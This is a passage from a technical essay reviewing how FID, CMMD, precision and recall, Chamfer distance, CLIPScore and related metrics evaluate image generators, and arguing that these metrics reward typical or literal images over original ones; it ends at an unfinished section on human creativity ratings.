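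Lee and Pak had instead pointed to how tightly packed the reference images are. They measured density by the distance from each image to its 80th nearest neighbour. They also measured the effective rank of each reference set, roughly the number of directions in which its images spread out. The two face collections were the densest and had effective ranks of 1,220 and 1,243, compared with 1,337 for COCO and 1,431 for ImageNet. Density accounted for 71% of the variation between reference sets in how FID responded to extra steps, and effective rank for 66%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added.

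I am cautious about those percentages because two of the six reference sets contained faces, so the statistics may reflect little more than a difference between faces and everything else. MJHQ-30K also fits the explanation badly. It is slightly less dense than COCO, so FID should have got worse at least as quickly, but it stayed nearly flat.

Lee and Pak recommend using FID with dense reference sets such as faces, where it follows image quality more closely. This is sensible advice for measuring fidelity but less helpful for measuring creativity. A dense reference set leaves less room for unusual pictures, since a generator compared with a set of faces, for example, can only score well by making faces.

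### Too few images

FID also depends on the number of images used. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues calculated it for the same StyleGAN2 face generator with different numbers of real and generated images. FID was 11.65 with 5,000 of each, 8.31 with 10,000, and 5.30 with 50,000. Repeating the calculation with new random images typically changed the result by only about 0.05, so repeating it at a single sample size would not have revealed this dependence.

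Calculating FID from a limited number of images tends to inflate it, because a sample's average almost never equals the true average. The formula squares the difference between the two sets' averages for each feature, so chance errors add up over the 2,048 features instead of cancelling out. Chance errors in the covariance matrices also increase the distance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that, for Gaussian features, this excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of images but in the worst case grows with the square of the number of features.

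They also measured the excess for seven ImageNet generators, using corrected estimates from 300,000 images as the standard. The usual FID was wrong by 3.59 on average with 10,000 images and by 0.63 with 50,000. By comparison, the FIDs of the two training methods compared in *Representation Conditioning for Generation* differed by 1.59 at one guidance scale and by 0.18 at another.

This error doesn't change a ranking if the excess is the same for every generator, and it was quite similar for these seven. But Chen and colleagues cite an artificial example, constructed by other researchers, in which FIDs from 50,000 samples consistently put two distributions in the wrong order.

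Researchers can remove much of the excess. Suppose FID from n images is too high by about a/n, where a is unknown. With twice as many images it is too high by only half that, so doubling the second result and subtracting the first cancels the error:

2 × (FID + a/2n) − (FID + a/n) = FID

The FID∞ method uses this idea. Applied to the StyleGAN2 results for 5,000 and 10,000 images, the formula gives 4.97. This is much closer than either result to the 5.30 from 50,000 images, which is itself still somewhat too high. With a more elaborate version, Chen and colleagues reduced the average error at 10,000 images from 3.59 to 0.14. But corrections can fail when there are too few images. Chen and colleagues' most accurate method at 50,000 images was off by more than 100 at 10,000.

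The choice of software can affect FID as much as the number of images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got an FID of 5.30 for their face generator with the original version of Inception-v3 and 3.69 with the version supplied with the PyTorch programming library. Stein and colleagues found that shrinking the real photographs by a different method changed one generator's FID by 1.0. FIDs from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the papers name the same reference set.

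Sample size is a particular problem for creative work, which tends to come in small sets. A designer might keep 40 images from a day's work, and a panel of experts might be willing to rate a few hundred. The usual FID of such a set would be largely the excess caused by the small sample, as it was for the 512 real photographs in the experiment with noise images. A small reference set causes the same problem, so a researcher might not have enough paintings to compare generated images with the work of a single painter.

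## Newer distances between generated and reference images

Researchers have proposed many replacements for FID, usually to measure realism and variety better. Some use a newer network than Inception-v3, some use a different formula, and some produce two numbers instead of one. All the measures below still compare generated images with existing ones, so they can achieve that aim without rewarding originality any more than FID does.

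### CMMD

In 2024, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, in *Rethinking FID*, proposed CMMD, which changes both the network and the formula. It uses CLIP, which learned from far more images than Inception-v3 did, and more varied ones. The formula, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares images in pairs instead of reducing each set to a mean and a covariance. If d is the distance between the embeddings of two images, their similarity is:

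similarity = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and Jayasumana and colleagues set it to 10. The squared MMD is then:

average similarity of two generated images + average similarity of two reference images − 2 × average similarity of a generated and a reference image

If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is 0. The result can be at most 2, and CMMD multiplies it by 1,000 to make typical values easier to read.

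Unlike FID, the MMD can detect differences between two sets with equal means and covariances. When Jayasumana and colleagues moved four clusters of points apart while keeping the means and covariances equal, the MMD rose from 0 to 244.9. In their tests, FID also needed more than 20,000 images to stabilize, while CMMD was stable with much smaller sets.

"Rethinking FID", which proposed CMMD, tested both metrics on distorted pictures from Muse, a text-to-image model. The test converted each picture into a grid of codes called tokens, gave each token a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and converted the grid back into a picture. The distorted pictures looked clearly worse, but their FID against COCO photographs improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while their CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190.

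Later evidence is less favourable to CMMD. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures with human ratings of image quality. For six generators, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.657 for CMMD and 0.771 for FID. On a second benchmark, with nine generators and a set of real images, it was 0.527 for CMMD and 0.648 for FID. With so few generators, a couple of swapped places in the rankings could account for the difference, but these results give no reason to think CMMD is closer than FID to human judgment.

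Jia and colleagues proposed a measure that compares how often each of 4,096 visual tokens, and each pair of neighbouring tokens, occurs in generated and real images. Its correlations were 0.829 and 0.867. It also performed better than FID on sketches and collages. But a generator still gets the best score by matching the real images' token frequencies exactly.

### Precision and recall

Changing the network or the formula still leaves a single number, and Lee and Kim point out that this doesn't show where the two sets differ. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argued that one number can't separate different kinds of failure, and proposed using two. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues developed a version that later papers often use or build on.

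They take 50,000 reference images and 50,000 generated ones and compute features with VGG-16, another image classifier. Around each reference image they draw a sphere in feature space, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour among the reference images. Together, the spheres make up the reference region. Spheres around the generated images make up the generated region in the same way. Then:

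precision = share of generated images inside the reference region

recall = share of reference images inside the generated region

Precision and recall can show differences that FID misses. Among the versions of the face generator StyleGAN that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared, two had almost the same FID, although one made good faces with limited variety and the other made varied faces that were nearly all malformed. The malformed faces had much lower precision. Another GAN had quite good FIDs for lemons and broccoli despite very low recall, because real photographs of lemons don't vary much, so missing most of that variation barely worsens FID.

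An original image that falls outside the reference region counts as a failure of precision, however far outside it lies. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) uses the term "mode invention" for producing kinds of image that the reference set lacks, and illustrates it with full recall and partial precision. A generator that made every chair in a furniture catalogue would fit that description whether its other images were chairs woven from frozen smoke or brown smears. Researchers might use the pattern to decide which images to look at, but they would still have to look at them to tell the original ones from the failures.

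Some variants favour typical images more directly. Density counts how many reference spheres contain each generated image, so an image in a crowded part of the reference set scores higher than one at the edge. *Rarity Score* (2022) presents this as protection against outliers in the reference set. α-precision counts the generated images that resemble the "most typical" share of the real ones, according to the survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021).

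A strange generated image can inflate recall. Because it is isolated, its third-nearest neighbour is far away, so it gets a huge sphere, which may contain reference images that look nothing like it.

### Training a generator to lower its FID

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested FID differently in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, by training generators to minimise it. This is possible because the formula lets you calculate how a small change to an image would change the score. The obstacle was that a reliable FID needs about 50,000 images, and adjusting a generator through all of them takes too much computing power.

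Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating FID from the stored features of the latest 50,000 images, but using only the newest 1,024 images to work out how the generator should change. Then they generated another 1,024, discarded the oldest, and repeated. In a second version, they replaced the stored features with running averages, from which they could calculate the mean and covariance.

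They started with a small generator already trained on ImageNet, whose FID was 3.31. Calculating FID from only 1,024 images at a time worsened it to 3.84. The store of 50,000 brought it down to 0.89, and the running averages to 0.81. Larger generators reached 0.72.

Real photographs score worse than this. ImageNet's separate validation set of 50,000 photographs has an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs. The two sets show the same categories but contain different pictures, so their means and covariances don't match exactly. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, had adjusted the generator specifically to match the training photographs' mean and covariance.

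FID may have almost nothing left to measure here. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 0.39 with 100,000 images for one of the generators that scored 0.72 with 50,000. Applying the correction for sample size (2 × 0.39 − 0.72) gives 0.06. This estimate is rough because the two groups may have processed the images differently, but it suggests that most of the 0.72 was error from using a limited sample.

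Yang and colleagues also trained the small generator to match the features of newer networks. With SigLIP2, which learned from images and text, its FID rose to 7.71, more than twice the starting value. Yet its objects looked better formed than those of the version trained on Inception-v3, which had the best FID. The likely reason is that training on Inception features corrects only the faults that affect those features. The comparison rests on the researchers' own impression of sample pictures, not on a human study.

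They also ran a stress test, optimising Inception-based scores with adjustments 100 times larger than usual. The generator's FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but its images had unnatural colours and obvious defects.

### A ratio over six networks

Because FID had stopped being informative for these generators, Yang and colleagues proposed an average over six networks: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. Fréchet distances from different networks are on very different scales, so they first divide each one by the distance for real validation photographs:

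ratio for one network = distance from generated to training images / distance from validation to training images

The final score is the mean of the six ratios. Validation photographs score 1 by definition, and a lower score is better. For the small generator, the results were:

| Network used in the extra training | FID | Six-network ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
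| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |

A larger generator trained with the same three networks reached an average ratio of 1.89. Its separate ratios were 0.46 for Inception-v3, 0.57 for ConvNeXt-v2, 1.74 for DINOv2, 0.35 for MAE, 2.46 for SigLIP2 and 5.77 for CLIP. It scored better than real photographs on three networks but far worse on CLIP, which was not used in training. The separate ratios are worth reporting too, because the average hides that gap.

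Yang and colleagues then asked seventeen participants to compare pairs of grids, each showing nine pictures of the same category, and choose the grid with higher visual fidelity. Across 2,929 votes, participants preferred the generators with the extra training to the originals. But they preferred real photographs to even the most successful generator, although its FID was much better than that of the photographs. Yang and colleagues say that the six-network ratio isn't a replacement for human evaluation either, because it still depends on the choice of networks and compares only means and covariances.

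With six networks, each ratio still falls, which counts as an improvement, as the images become more like the training set. In another experiment, they gave two versions of a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the same extra training with different reference sets. The first set contained three million realistic photographs, and the second contained 60,000 stylised pictures generated by GPT-4o. In the sample pictures, the first version tended towards photorealism and the second towards the stylised look. Minimising the distance taught the model to imitate the style of its reference set.

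A follow-up, *AdvFD* (2026), uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for improving the score while generated images still differ from real ones. To counter this, it adds a network that keeps changing during training to detect differences the fixed networks miss. This should make the generated images imitate real ones more thoroughly.

### Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues, writing in November 2026, wanted two separate numbers, as with precision and recall, but without the spheres. Their Chamfer distance uses only the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in the other set:

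Chamfer-Fidelity = average distance from a generated image to the nearest real image

Chamfer-Coverage = average distance from a real image to the nearest generated image

A comparison of two fast ImageNet generators, Drifting-L and iMF-XL/2, used Inception-v3 features for FID and DINOv2 features for two Chamfer distances, one measuring fidelity and the other coverage. Lower is better on all three measures. Drifting-L had the better FID (1.24 against 1.48), but iMF-XL/2 had better fidelity (61.67 against 68.96) and coverage (54.47 against 57.05).

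Vashist and colleagues take this as a failure of FID, which is plausible but rests on other automatic measures instead of human ratings. The comparison also doesn't show that the Chamfer formula reversed the order. When they calculated an ordinary Fréchet distance from DINOv2 features, iMF-XL/2 again scored better, 138.65 to 213.14, so changing the network was enough to reverse it.

The evidence against using spheres to measure precision is stronger. Vashist and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to encoded versions of 5,000 images from the web and compared the results with the originals. Precision stayed at 1.00 throughout because the distorted images were still inside the spheres around the originals, but Chamfer-Fidelity worsened steadily, from 31.38 to 34.96.

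Chamfer-Fidelity's sensitivity to distance helps it detect damage but also penalizes originality. Precision gives full credit to any image inside the reference region, even one that isn't especially close to any photograph. Chamfer-Fidelity gets worse with any distance from the reference images, and an exact copy of one scores a perfect 0. In Inception features, 10,000 real ImageNet photographs scored 10.59 against 10,000 others, while images from iMF-XL/2 scored 10.50, so the generated images were slightly closer to existing photographs than other real photographs were.

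Vashist and colleagues interpret a large distance from real images as a sign that a generated image is unrealistic. They found that the generated images farthest from any real one had cluttered compositions, while the closest were clean and well formed. Some of the clutter may have been a fault, but a deliberately crowded image could also score poorly.

### An image unlike anything in the reference set

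A small example shows how an original image affects the scores. Suppose each image has only one feature, and ten reference images have the whole-number values from 1 to 10. One generator copies all ten. Another copies the first nine and makes one new image with the value 30 or 300. In this example, each sphere reaches only to the nearest neighbour, and the MMD calculation includes each image's similarity to itself, so that identical sets score 0.

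| Measure | All ten copied | New image at 30 | New image at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 0 | 29.2 | 8,179 |
| MMD² × 1,000 (lower is better) | 0 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Precision (higher is better) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Recall (higher is better) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chamfer-Fidelity (lower is better) | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| Chamfer-Coverage (lower is better) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Copying gets the best possible score on every measure, and the new image improves none of the scores. The measures differ in how severely they penalise it. The Fréchet distance, which also underlies the six-network ratio, grows roughly with the square of the image's distance, and Chamfer-Fidelity grows in direct proportion to that distance. Precision falls by a fixed amount. MMD levels off because an image can't be less than 0% similar to the others, although reported CMMD values are so far below the maximum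 of 2,000 that this limit probably matters little in practice. Recall stays at 1 only because the generated region still contains every reference image.

As with FID, a strange image can sometimes improve an MMD or another Fréchet distance if the generator's other images are too alike. The typicality argument therefore needs the same qualification for these distances, but a failed image at the same position in feature space would improve them by the same amount.

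### Why better fidelity measures are still useful

Defenders of these measures can reply that a creative image needs value as well as novelty, and melted hands or smeared textures make a picture less valuable for many purposes. A measure that detects such faults better than FID does would therefore help assess value, even if it didn't help assess novelty.

Jayasumana and colleagues generated images for 1,633 prompts with the full Muse model and with a version that stopped refining its images early. They used the same random seeds for both, so the images in each pair had the same content and differed mainly in quality. Three people judged each pair. The full model won 92.5% of the comparisons and the shortened version won 6.9%. The shortened version had the better (lower) FID, 18.42 against 21.40, but the full model had the better (lower) CMMD, 0.721 against 0.951, which matches the raters'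 preference.

I find this reply convincing as long as the images being compared have the same content. If two versions of a generator both draw a boat in a living room, the odd subject should move both sets of images away from the reference photographs by a similar amount, and the remaining difference may reflect how well each version drew it. But if one generator draws the boat in a living room and the other draws it on a lake, a fidelity measure can't separate the unusual idea from poor execution. A researcher could avoid the problem by using ordinary prompts to compare how well the generators draw, and judging the originality of their ideas separately.

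Fidelity is also only one kind of value. With COCO as the reference set, these measures would tend to score a photorealistic boat above a loose ink drawing of one, even for a children's book that needed the drawing.

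## How CLIPScore is computed, and why it favours literal images

CLIPScore compares each image only with its text, so its formula does not penalise an image for being unlike existing photographs. Whether it is fairer than FID to creative images depends on what counts as a match, and therefore on how CLIP learned to compare images with texts.

### How CLIP learned to match images and captions

CLIP's developers collected its training data by running 500,000 search queries and keeping up to 20,000 image–caption pairs for each. They then trained CLIP on batches of pairs. A tiny batch might contain four pictures, showing a dog on a beach, a birthday cake, a red bus and a violin, along with their captions. CLIP turns each picture and each caption into an embedding and calculates the similarity of every picture to every caption, which gives 16 numbers. Contrastive training adjusts CLIP to raise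 the four similarities for true pairs and lower the twelve for mismatches.

More exactly, if s is the similarity between a picture and a caption, and t is a constant that sets how sharply the captions compete, training tries to bring this share close to 1 for each picture:

share of the true caption = exp(s_true / t) / sum of exp(s / t) over all captions in the batch

CLIP is also trained to pick the matching picture for each caption. It can match pictures and captions well without encoding much about a scene. To find the caption for a picture of someone cutting a cake among captions about a dog, a bus and a violin, it only has to recognise the cake, not who is cutting it.

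*RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) points out two limits of this design. The captions' shares add up to 1, so captions compete even when several fit the image. CLIP also reduces each image to a single embedding, which makes it less sensitive to small details.

### The formula and its different scales

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Hessel and colleagues defined the score as:

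CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

*CLIPScore: A Reference-free Evaluation Metric for Image Captioning* reports finding no negative cosines between image and text embeddings, with values mostly between 0 and 0.4. CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5, which stretches that range to 0 to 1. If one image has a cosine of 0.30 with its prompt and another has 0.26, their CLIPScores are 0.75 and 0.65. The corresponding angles are about 72.5 and 74.9 degrees, so even the better match is much closer to a right angle than to perfect alignment, and a gap of 0.10 in the score comes from a difference of less than three degrees.

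Many papers use a different scale. Lu and colleagues define CLIPScore as 100 times the cosine, and so does *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), a paper on making diffusion models faster. Others report the cosine itself.

| Cosine | Original CLIPScore | 100 × cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 30 |
| 0.26 | 0.65 | 26 |

A score of 0.65 in one paper and 26 in another may therefore be the same result. Converting the scales isn't always enough to make scores comparable, because different versions of CLIP give different cosines for the same image and text.

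### What the 2021 paper tested

Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore with people's ratings of captions using Kendall's tau, which is based on how often the score and the raters put pairs of captions in the same order and how often they disagree. Multiplied by 100, it is about 0 for an unrelated score and 100 for perfect agreement. On 17,000 expert judgments of captions for photographs, CLIPScore reached 51.2. The best earlier measure reached 50.1, and BLEU-4, which counts overlapping words, reached 30.8. CLIPScore's lead over the best earlier measure was small, but it used no human-written captions, while the other measures used four or five.

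CLIP might have seen some of those photographs during training, so the researchers also tried 250 personal photographs that nobody had posted online. They generated two captions for each and chose the more accurate one. CLIPScore agreed with their majority choice 86% of the time, compared with 93% agreement among the researchers. In another test, each of 32,000 photographs had a correct caption and one with a single noun changed, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore was higher for the correct caption 87% of the time.

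All these captions were literal descriptions. CLIPScore matched human judgments less well when a good caption went beyond what the picture showed. In one collection, people wrote comments in an assigned personality, such as dramatic or sympathetic. Raters found these comments more engaging than plain descriptions in 65% of 2,400 comparisons, but CLIPScore was higher for the plain description 80% of the time. When both captions were personality comments, CLIPScore agreed with the raters 57% of the time, no better than a rule based on caption length alone.

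For captions of news photographs, CLIPScore matched people's choices in 65% of cases, while METEOR, which compares a caption's words with those of a human-written one, matched them in 93%. CLIPScore typically gave too low a score to captions with information that no one could verify from the picture, such as the name of the club whose tour included a particular dining room.

The difficulty wasn't only that these pictures were unusual, because CLIPScore performed reasonably well on descriptions of screenshots and memes posted on Twitter. On clip art, it did much better than guessing, but worse than measures that used human-written captions.

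An engaging caption isn't necessarily a creative one, so the personality test is only indirect evidence about creativity. The 2021 paper also doesn't show how well CLIPScore ranks different pictures for the same prompt.

### Why invention beyond the prompt earns nothing

Suppose one generator responds to the prompt "a chair" with a plain wooden chair and another with a chair woven from frozen smoke. CLIPScore depends only on the embeddings of the image and the prompt, so it can't measure whether anyone has drawn such a chair before. The smoke would raise the score only if it moved the image's embedding closer to the prompt's, which seems unlikely.

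The smoke could easily lower the score. As a simplified example, suppose the plain image's embedding has a length of 10, and the part pointing in the direction of "a chair" has a length of 3. The cosine is 3/10, or 0.30. Now suppose the smoke adds a part of length 5, at right angles to the rest of the embedding. The chair part is still 3, but the total length is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2. The cosine falls to 0.27 and the CLIPScore falls from 0.75 to 0.67. CLIP doesn't add a separate part for each idea, but the example shows how content unrelated to the prompt can lower the score. A pile of rubbish beside the wooden chair could have the same effect as the smoke.

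*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (Golan, Nitzan and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for both ordinary and inventive pictures. While the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5 is making a picture of a pet, the paper's method repeatedly asks a vision-language model what the unfinished picture shows. If the answer is "cat", the method steers the picture away from cats. The finished animals mostly don't belong to any familiar species. Over four categories (pets, plants, garments and vehicles), the average cosine was 0.282 for ordinary pictures and 0.264 for the inventive ones. On the original scale, that is a drop from about 0.71 to 0.66.

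Golan and colleagues therefore use the score to check that an image still belongs to its category, and don't try to maximise it. They argue that a creative pet with a lower score than a typical cat may be the better creation.

They also asked 25 people to rate pictures from 1 to 5 for novelty and for how well they fitted their category. The method's pictures averaged 4.55 for novelty and 4.50 for fit. Pictures made by prompting Stable Diffusion 3.5 for a "creative" or "new type of" object averaged 1.75 for novelty and 4.89 for fit. Yet the average cosine for creative prompting was 0.267, almost the same as the method's 0.264. The comparison is rough, because the ratings covered eight categories and the cosines only four, but it suggests that novelty has little effect on CLIPScore, rather than consistently lowering it.

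A high score doesn't guarantee a usable object either. ConceptLab, a rival method that optimises similarity in CLIP's embeddings, had a slightly higher average cosine similarity, 0.270, but it sometimes produced cups that couldn't hold a drink and sofas with nowhere to sit. People rated its pictures only 3.95 for fit.

If the prompt is "a chair woven from frozen smoke", the smoke chair should outscore the wooden one. CLIPScore is useful to an illustrator who already has a definite idea and wants to know whether the generator has carried it out. But the illustrator invented that chair, and the score reflects only how well the generator followed the idea, not anything it added.

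### Metaphors and similes

An abstract prompt such as "loneliness" leaves more to the generator, because loneliness can't be photographed directly. A literal picture might show someone sitting alone on a bench, while a more metaphorical one might show a table laid for two, with dust on one of the plates. People have probably used the word in captions for solitary figures far more often than for dusty plates, so CLIP would probably score the bench picture higher, even if viewers found the table more moving.

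*A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (2026) measured CLIP scores for pictures that evoke a concept through things associated with it, such as a crown for monarchy. Most scored between 20 and 25 (cosine similarity times 100), with a peak around 22.5. The paper puts the expected score for direct depictions near 30 and cites the lower scores as evidence that its pictures are suitably indirect. A researcher using CLIPScore to rank generators would treat the same low scores as a fault. The comparison with 30 is loose, though, since a picture's similarity to a single word may differ from its similarity to a full caption.

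The most direct evidence comes from *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Ozaki et al., 2026). One of its example prompts is "a man is eating bread as hard as stone". The picture should show hard bread, but a generator may put an actual stone in it. The researchers gave five generators 1,576 prompts written around 80 kinds of object that an automatic detector can recognise. The unwanted object appeared in 30% to 61% of the images, depending on the generator.

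Three graduate students with training in linguistics or a related field then rated 500 of the images on two five-point scales. One recorded how clearly the object in the comparison was visible, and the other how well the image reflected the meaning of the whole sentence. The correlations were:

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore and visibility of the object | 0.38 |
| CLIPScore and match to the meaning | −0.04 |
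| Visibility of the object and match to the meaning | −0.60 |

The more clearly the stone was visible, the lower people rated the picture's match to the sentence's meaning. CLIPScore tended to rise with the stone's visibility and had almost no relation to these ratings. Checking whether the detector found the unwanted object predicted the ratings much better, with a correlation of about 0.51 in the expected direction.

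Wang and colleagues also tried to correct the mistake. Whenever the detector found the unwanted object, they generated the picture again from different starting noise, up to five times. For Qwen-Image, the most literal of the five generators, this cut the share of images with the object from 61% to 24%, but the average CLIPScore also fell, from 30.17 to 29.36. The score fell slightly for the other four generators too, so a researcher relying on CLIPScore would have concluded that the correction made all five slightly worse.

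The similes were about concrete objects, and a picture that leaves out the stone may not show that the bread is hard. The study also measured understanding of a prompt, not creativity. Still, a score that doesn't track the meaning of a simple comparison is unlikely to track that of a subtler visual metaphor.

An older study, *IRFL* (Yosef, Bitton and Shahaf, 2023), shows that CLIP captures some figurative meaning but usually gives a higher score to pictures of objects named in an idiom. *IRFL* tested several versions of CLIP on idioms, each presented with its definition and four pictures. One picture showed the figurative meaning, one or two showed objects named in the idiom, and the rest were random. CLIP scored the figurative picture highest only 14% to 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, while people chose it 97% of the time. When all the wrong pictures were random,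 CLIP's accuracy rose to between 60% and 71%.

### "A red cube on a blue sphere"

CLIPScore isn't a strict test of literal accuracy either. CLIP often gives "a red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere" nearly the same similarity to an image, although the two captions describe different pictures. Researchers call this behaving like a bag of words, because CLIP registers which words are present but largely loses their arrangement.

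Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested this on three sets of computer-generated scenes, each containing two objects. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one that swapped the objects' attributes. Its accuracy was 56%, 51% and 50%, compared with 50% for guessing. It did far better when Hessel and colleagues changed a noun, presumably because a wrong noun names something that isn't in the picture, while a swapped colour still appears on the other object.

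CLIP's image and text embeddings both record which colour belongs to which object, but not in a way that the cosine can compare, so the information is lost when CLIP matches text to image. To test whether the embeddings held this information, the researchers trained simple classifiers to work out, for example, the colour of the cube from the image's embedding alone, and did the same with the text's embedding. On combinations that hadn't appeared in training, the classifiers were right 95% to 99% of the time for images and 99% to 100% for texts.

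The researchers recovered part of this information by multiplying every text embedding by a single matrix, trained using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. They think CLIP's original training did too little to align the information across image and text embeddings. That makes sense, since a batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different arrangement.

The weakness remains hard to repair. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger version of CLIP on about 24,000 questions about how things in a photograph relate to each other, and CLIP chose the right caption 53.75% of the time. On 410 pairs of photographs that show the same objects in different arrangements, it matched both photographs to the right captions for four pairs. The paper's own method, which matches individual words to regions of the image, raised these results to 57.19% and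 17 pairs.

This matters for creative images because an unusual combination often depends on how familiar things are arranged. Suppose the prompt is "a horse riding an astronaut" and the generator draws an astronaut riding a horse. The picture contains everything the prompt names, so it might score nearly as well as the picture the user wanted. Falling back on the familiar arrangement may therefore lower a generator's CLIPScore very little.

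### Asking a question instead

Newer scores use a vision-language model, which processes the image and the text together instead of reducing each to a separate embedding. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) describes one called VQAScore. It puts the prompt into a fixed question, "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes".

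VQAScore seems to be an improvement on CLIPScore. In *GenAI-Bench* (2024), researchers generated nine candidate images for each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Selecting by VQAScore improved people's ratings of how well the images matched their prompts more than selecting by any other score tested, including CLIPScore.

It still measures prompt match. If you ask whether a picture shows "a chair", the right answer is yes for both the wooden chair and the smoke chair. That is fairer than a score that falls because of the smoke, but it doesn't reward the inventive chair. A vision-language model might also give a probability of 0.99 for an ordinary chair and 0.90 for one that looks half like a cloud, and a researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring candidate would then discard the cloud-like chair.

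Questions can also cover meaning, provided someone has first stated what the image is supposed to mean. *MetaCLUE* (2022) had already warned that neither FID nor CLIP scores were reliable for visual metaphors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Concepts*, built a test from 1,500 visual metaphors found on Pinterest, such as a cigarette whose shadow is shaped like a handgun. For each metaphor, they recorded the two things it connects, how the picture combines them, which parts correspond, and the intended message. They turned these notes into multiple-choice questions and had a vision-language model answer them for newly generated images.

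On 200 images, the model's answers agreed fairly well with those of five trained people. Its balanced accuracy, which corrects for some answers being more common than others, was about 80% overall and 84% for questions about meaning. This kind of evaluation can therefore detect much of what CLIPScore missed in the study of similes. It also gives more useful information than a single number. For example, the strongest generator, GPT Image 1.5, conveyed the intended meaning in 97.6% of cases but got only 76.5% of the correspondences between parts right.

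But the generators didn't have to invent the metaphors. The prompts named the two things to connect and stated the message, and the correct answers came from an existing picture. Several generators merged the cigarette and the gun into one object instead of using a shadow, which Chen and colleagues counted as a structural error. That is reasonable in a test of whether a generator follows instructions. But if the same scoring were used to measure creativity, it would penalise a generator for using a different metaphor, even if viewers thought the new one was better.

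### Why the guidance scale pulls the two scores apart

FID and CLIPScore often favour different images, as you can see by changing a diffusion model's guidance scale. At each denoising step, the model makes one estimate using the prompt and another without it. It then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Here w is the guidance scale. If w is 1, the result is the estimate with the prompt. Suppose one number in the estimate is 2 without the prompt and 3 with it. If w is 7.5, the guided value is 2 + 7.5 × 1, or 9.5, so the prompt raises the number by 7.5 instead of 1.

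*Tortoise and Hare Guidance* varied this setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, using COCO captions and photographs. Some of the results were:

| Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | CMMD (lower is better) | 100 × cosine (higher is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8.44 | 0.567 | 25.15 | −0.29 |
| 3.5 | 9.14 | 0.542 | 25.69 | −0.09 |
| 5.5 | 12.03 | 0.562 | 26.11 | 0.07 |
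| 8.5 | 14.90 | 0.603 | 26.37 | 0.17 |

Between the lowest and highest settings, the CLIP score rose by about 1.2 points, or 0.03 on the original CLIPScore scale, while FID worsened by 77%. The best of these settings is 2.5 by FID, 3.5 by CMMD and 8.5 by CLIPScore, although the model is the same throughout. ImageReward also favoured 8.5, and the paper found that some images made at 2.5 had poor details or didn't fully match their prompts.

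FID seems to be best at a fairly low guidance scale, and raising the scale further improves the prompt match but worsens FID. In *Representation Conditioning for Generation*, FID was better at a scale of 2 than at 1.

This is partly because stronger guidance reduces variety. Golan and colleagues describe a trade-off between diverse images that follow the prompt less closely and more typical images that follow it well. FID can penalise the loss of variety, but CLIPScore does not measure how much the images differ. Suppose a generator makes a hundred pictures of a chair, and their average cosine is 0.28 and the highest is 0.31. If it returned the highest-scoring picture a hundred times instead, the average would rise to 0.31.

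Reporting both FID and CLIPScore can help detect a generator that repeats itself. But an inventive generator could score worse on both if its pictures were unlike the reference photographs and contained things the prompts hadn't mentioned.

Lowering the guidance scale isn't a reliable way to get inventive images either, because it mainly adds variety rather than novelty. Golan and colleagues used a moderate guidance scale of 4.5 by default and got their unfamiliar animals by changing what the model steered away from.

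## Whether the scores agree with human ratings of creativity

Much of the evidence so far is indirect, since it concerns realism, literal captions or similes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *A study of the evaluation metrics for generative images containing combinational creativity*, where people rated the creativity of images and the automatic scores were checked against their ratings. (This Wang did not lead the simile study.) The images came from the first DALL·E, which OpenAI presented in January 2021 and newer models overtook long ago, but the test is still worth examining because so few others exist.

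### Avocado armchairs and porcupine cubes

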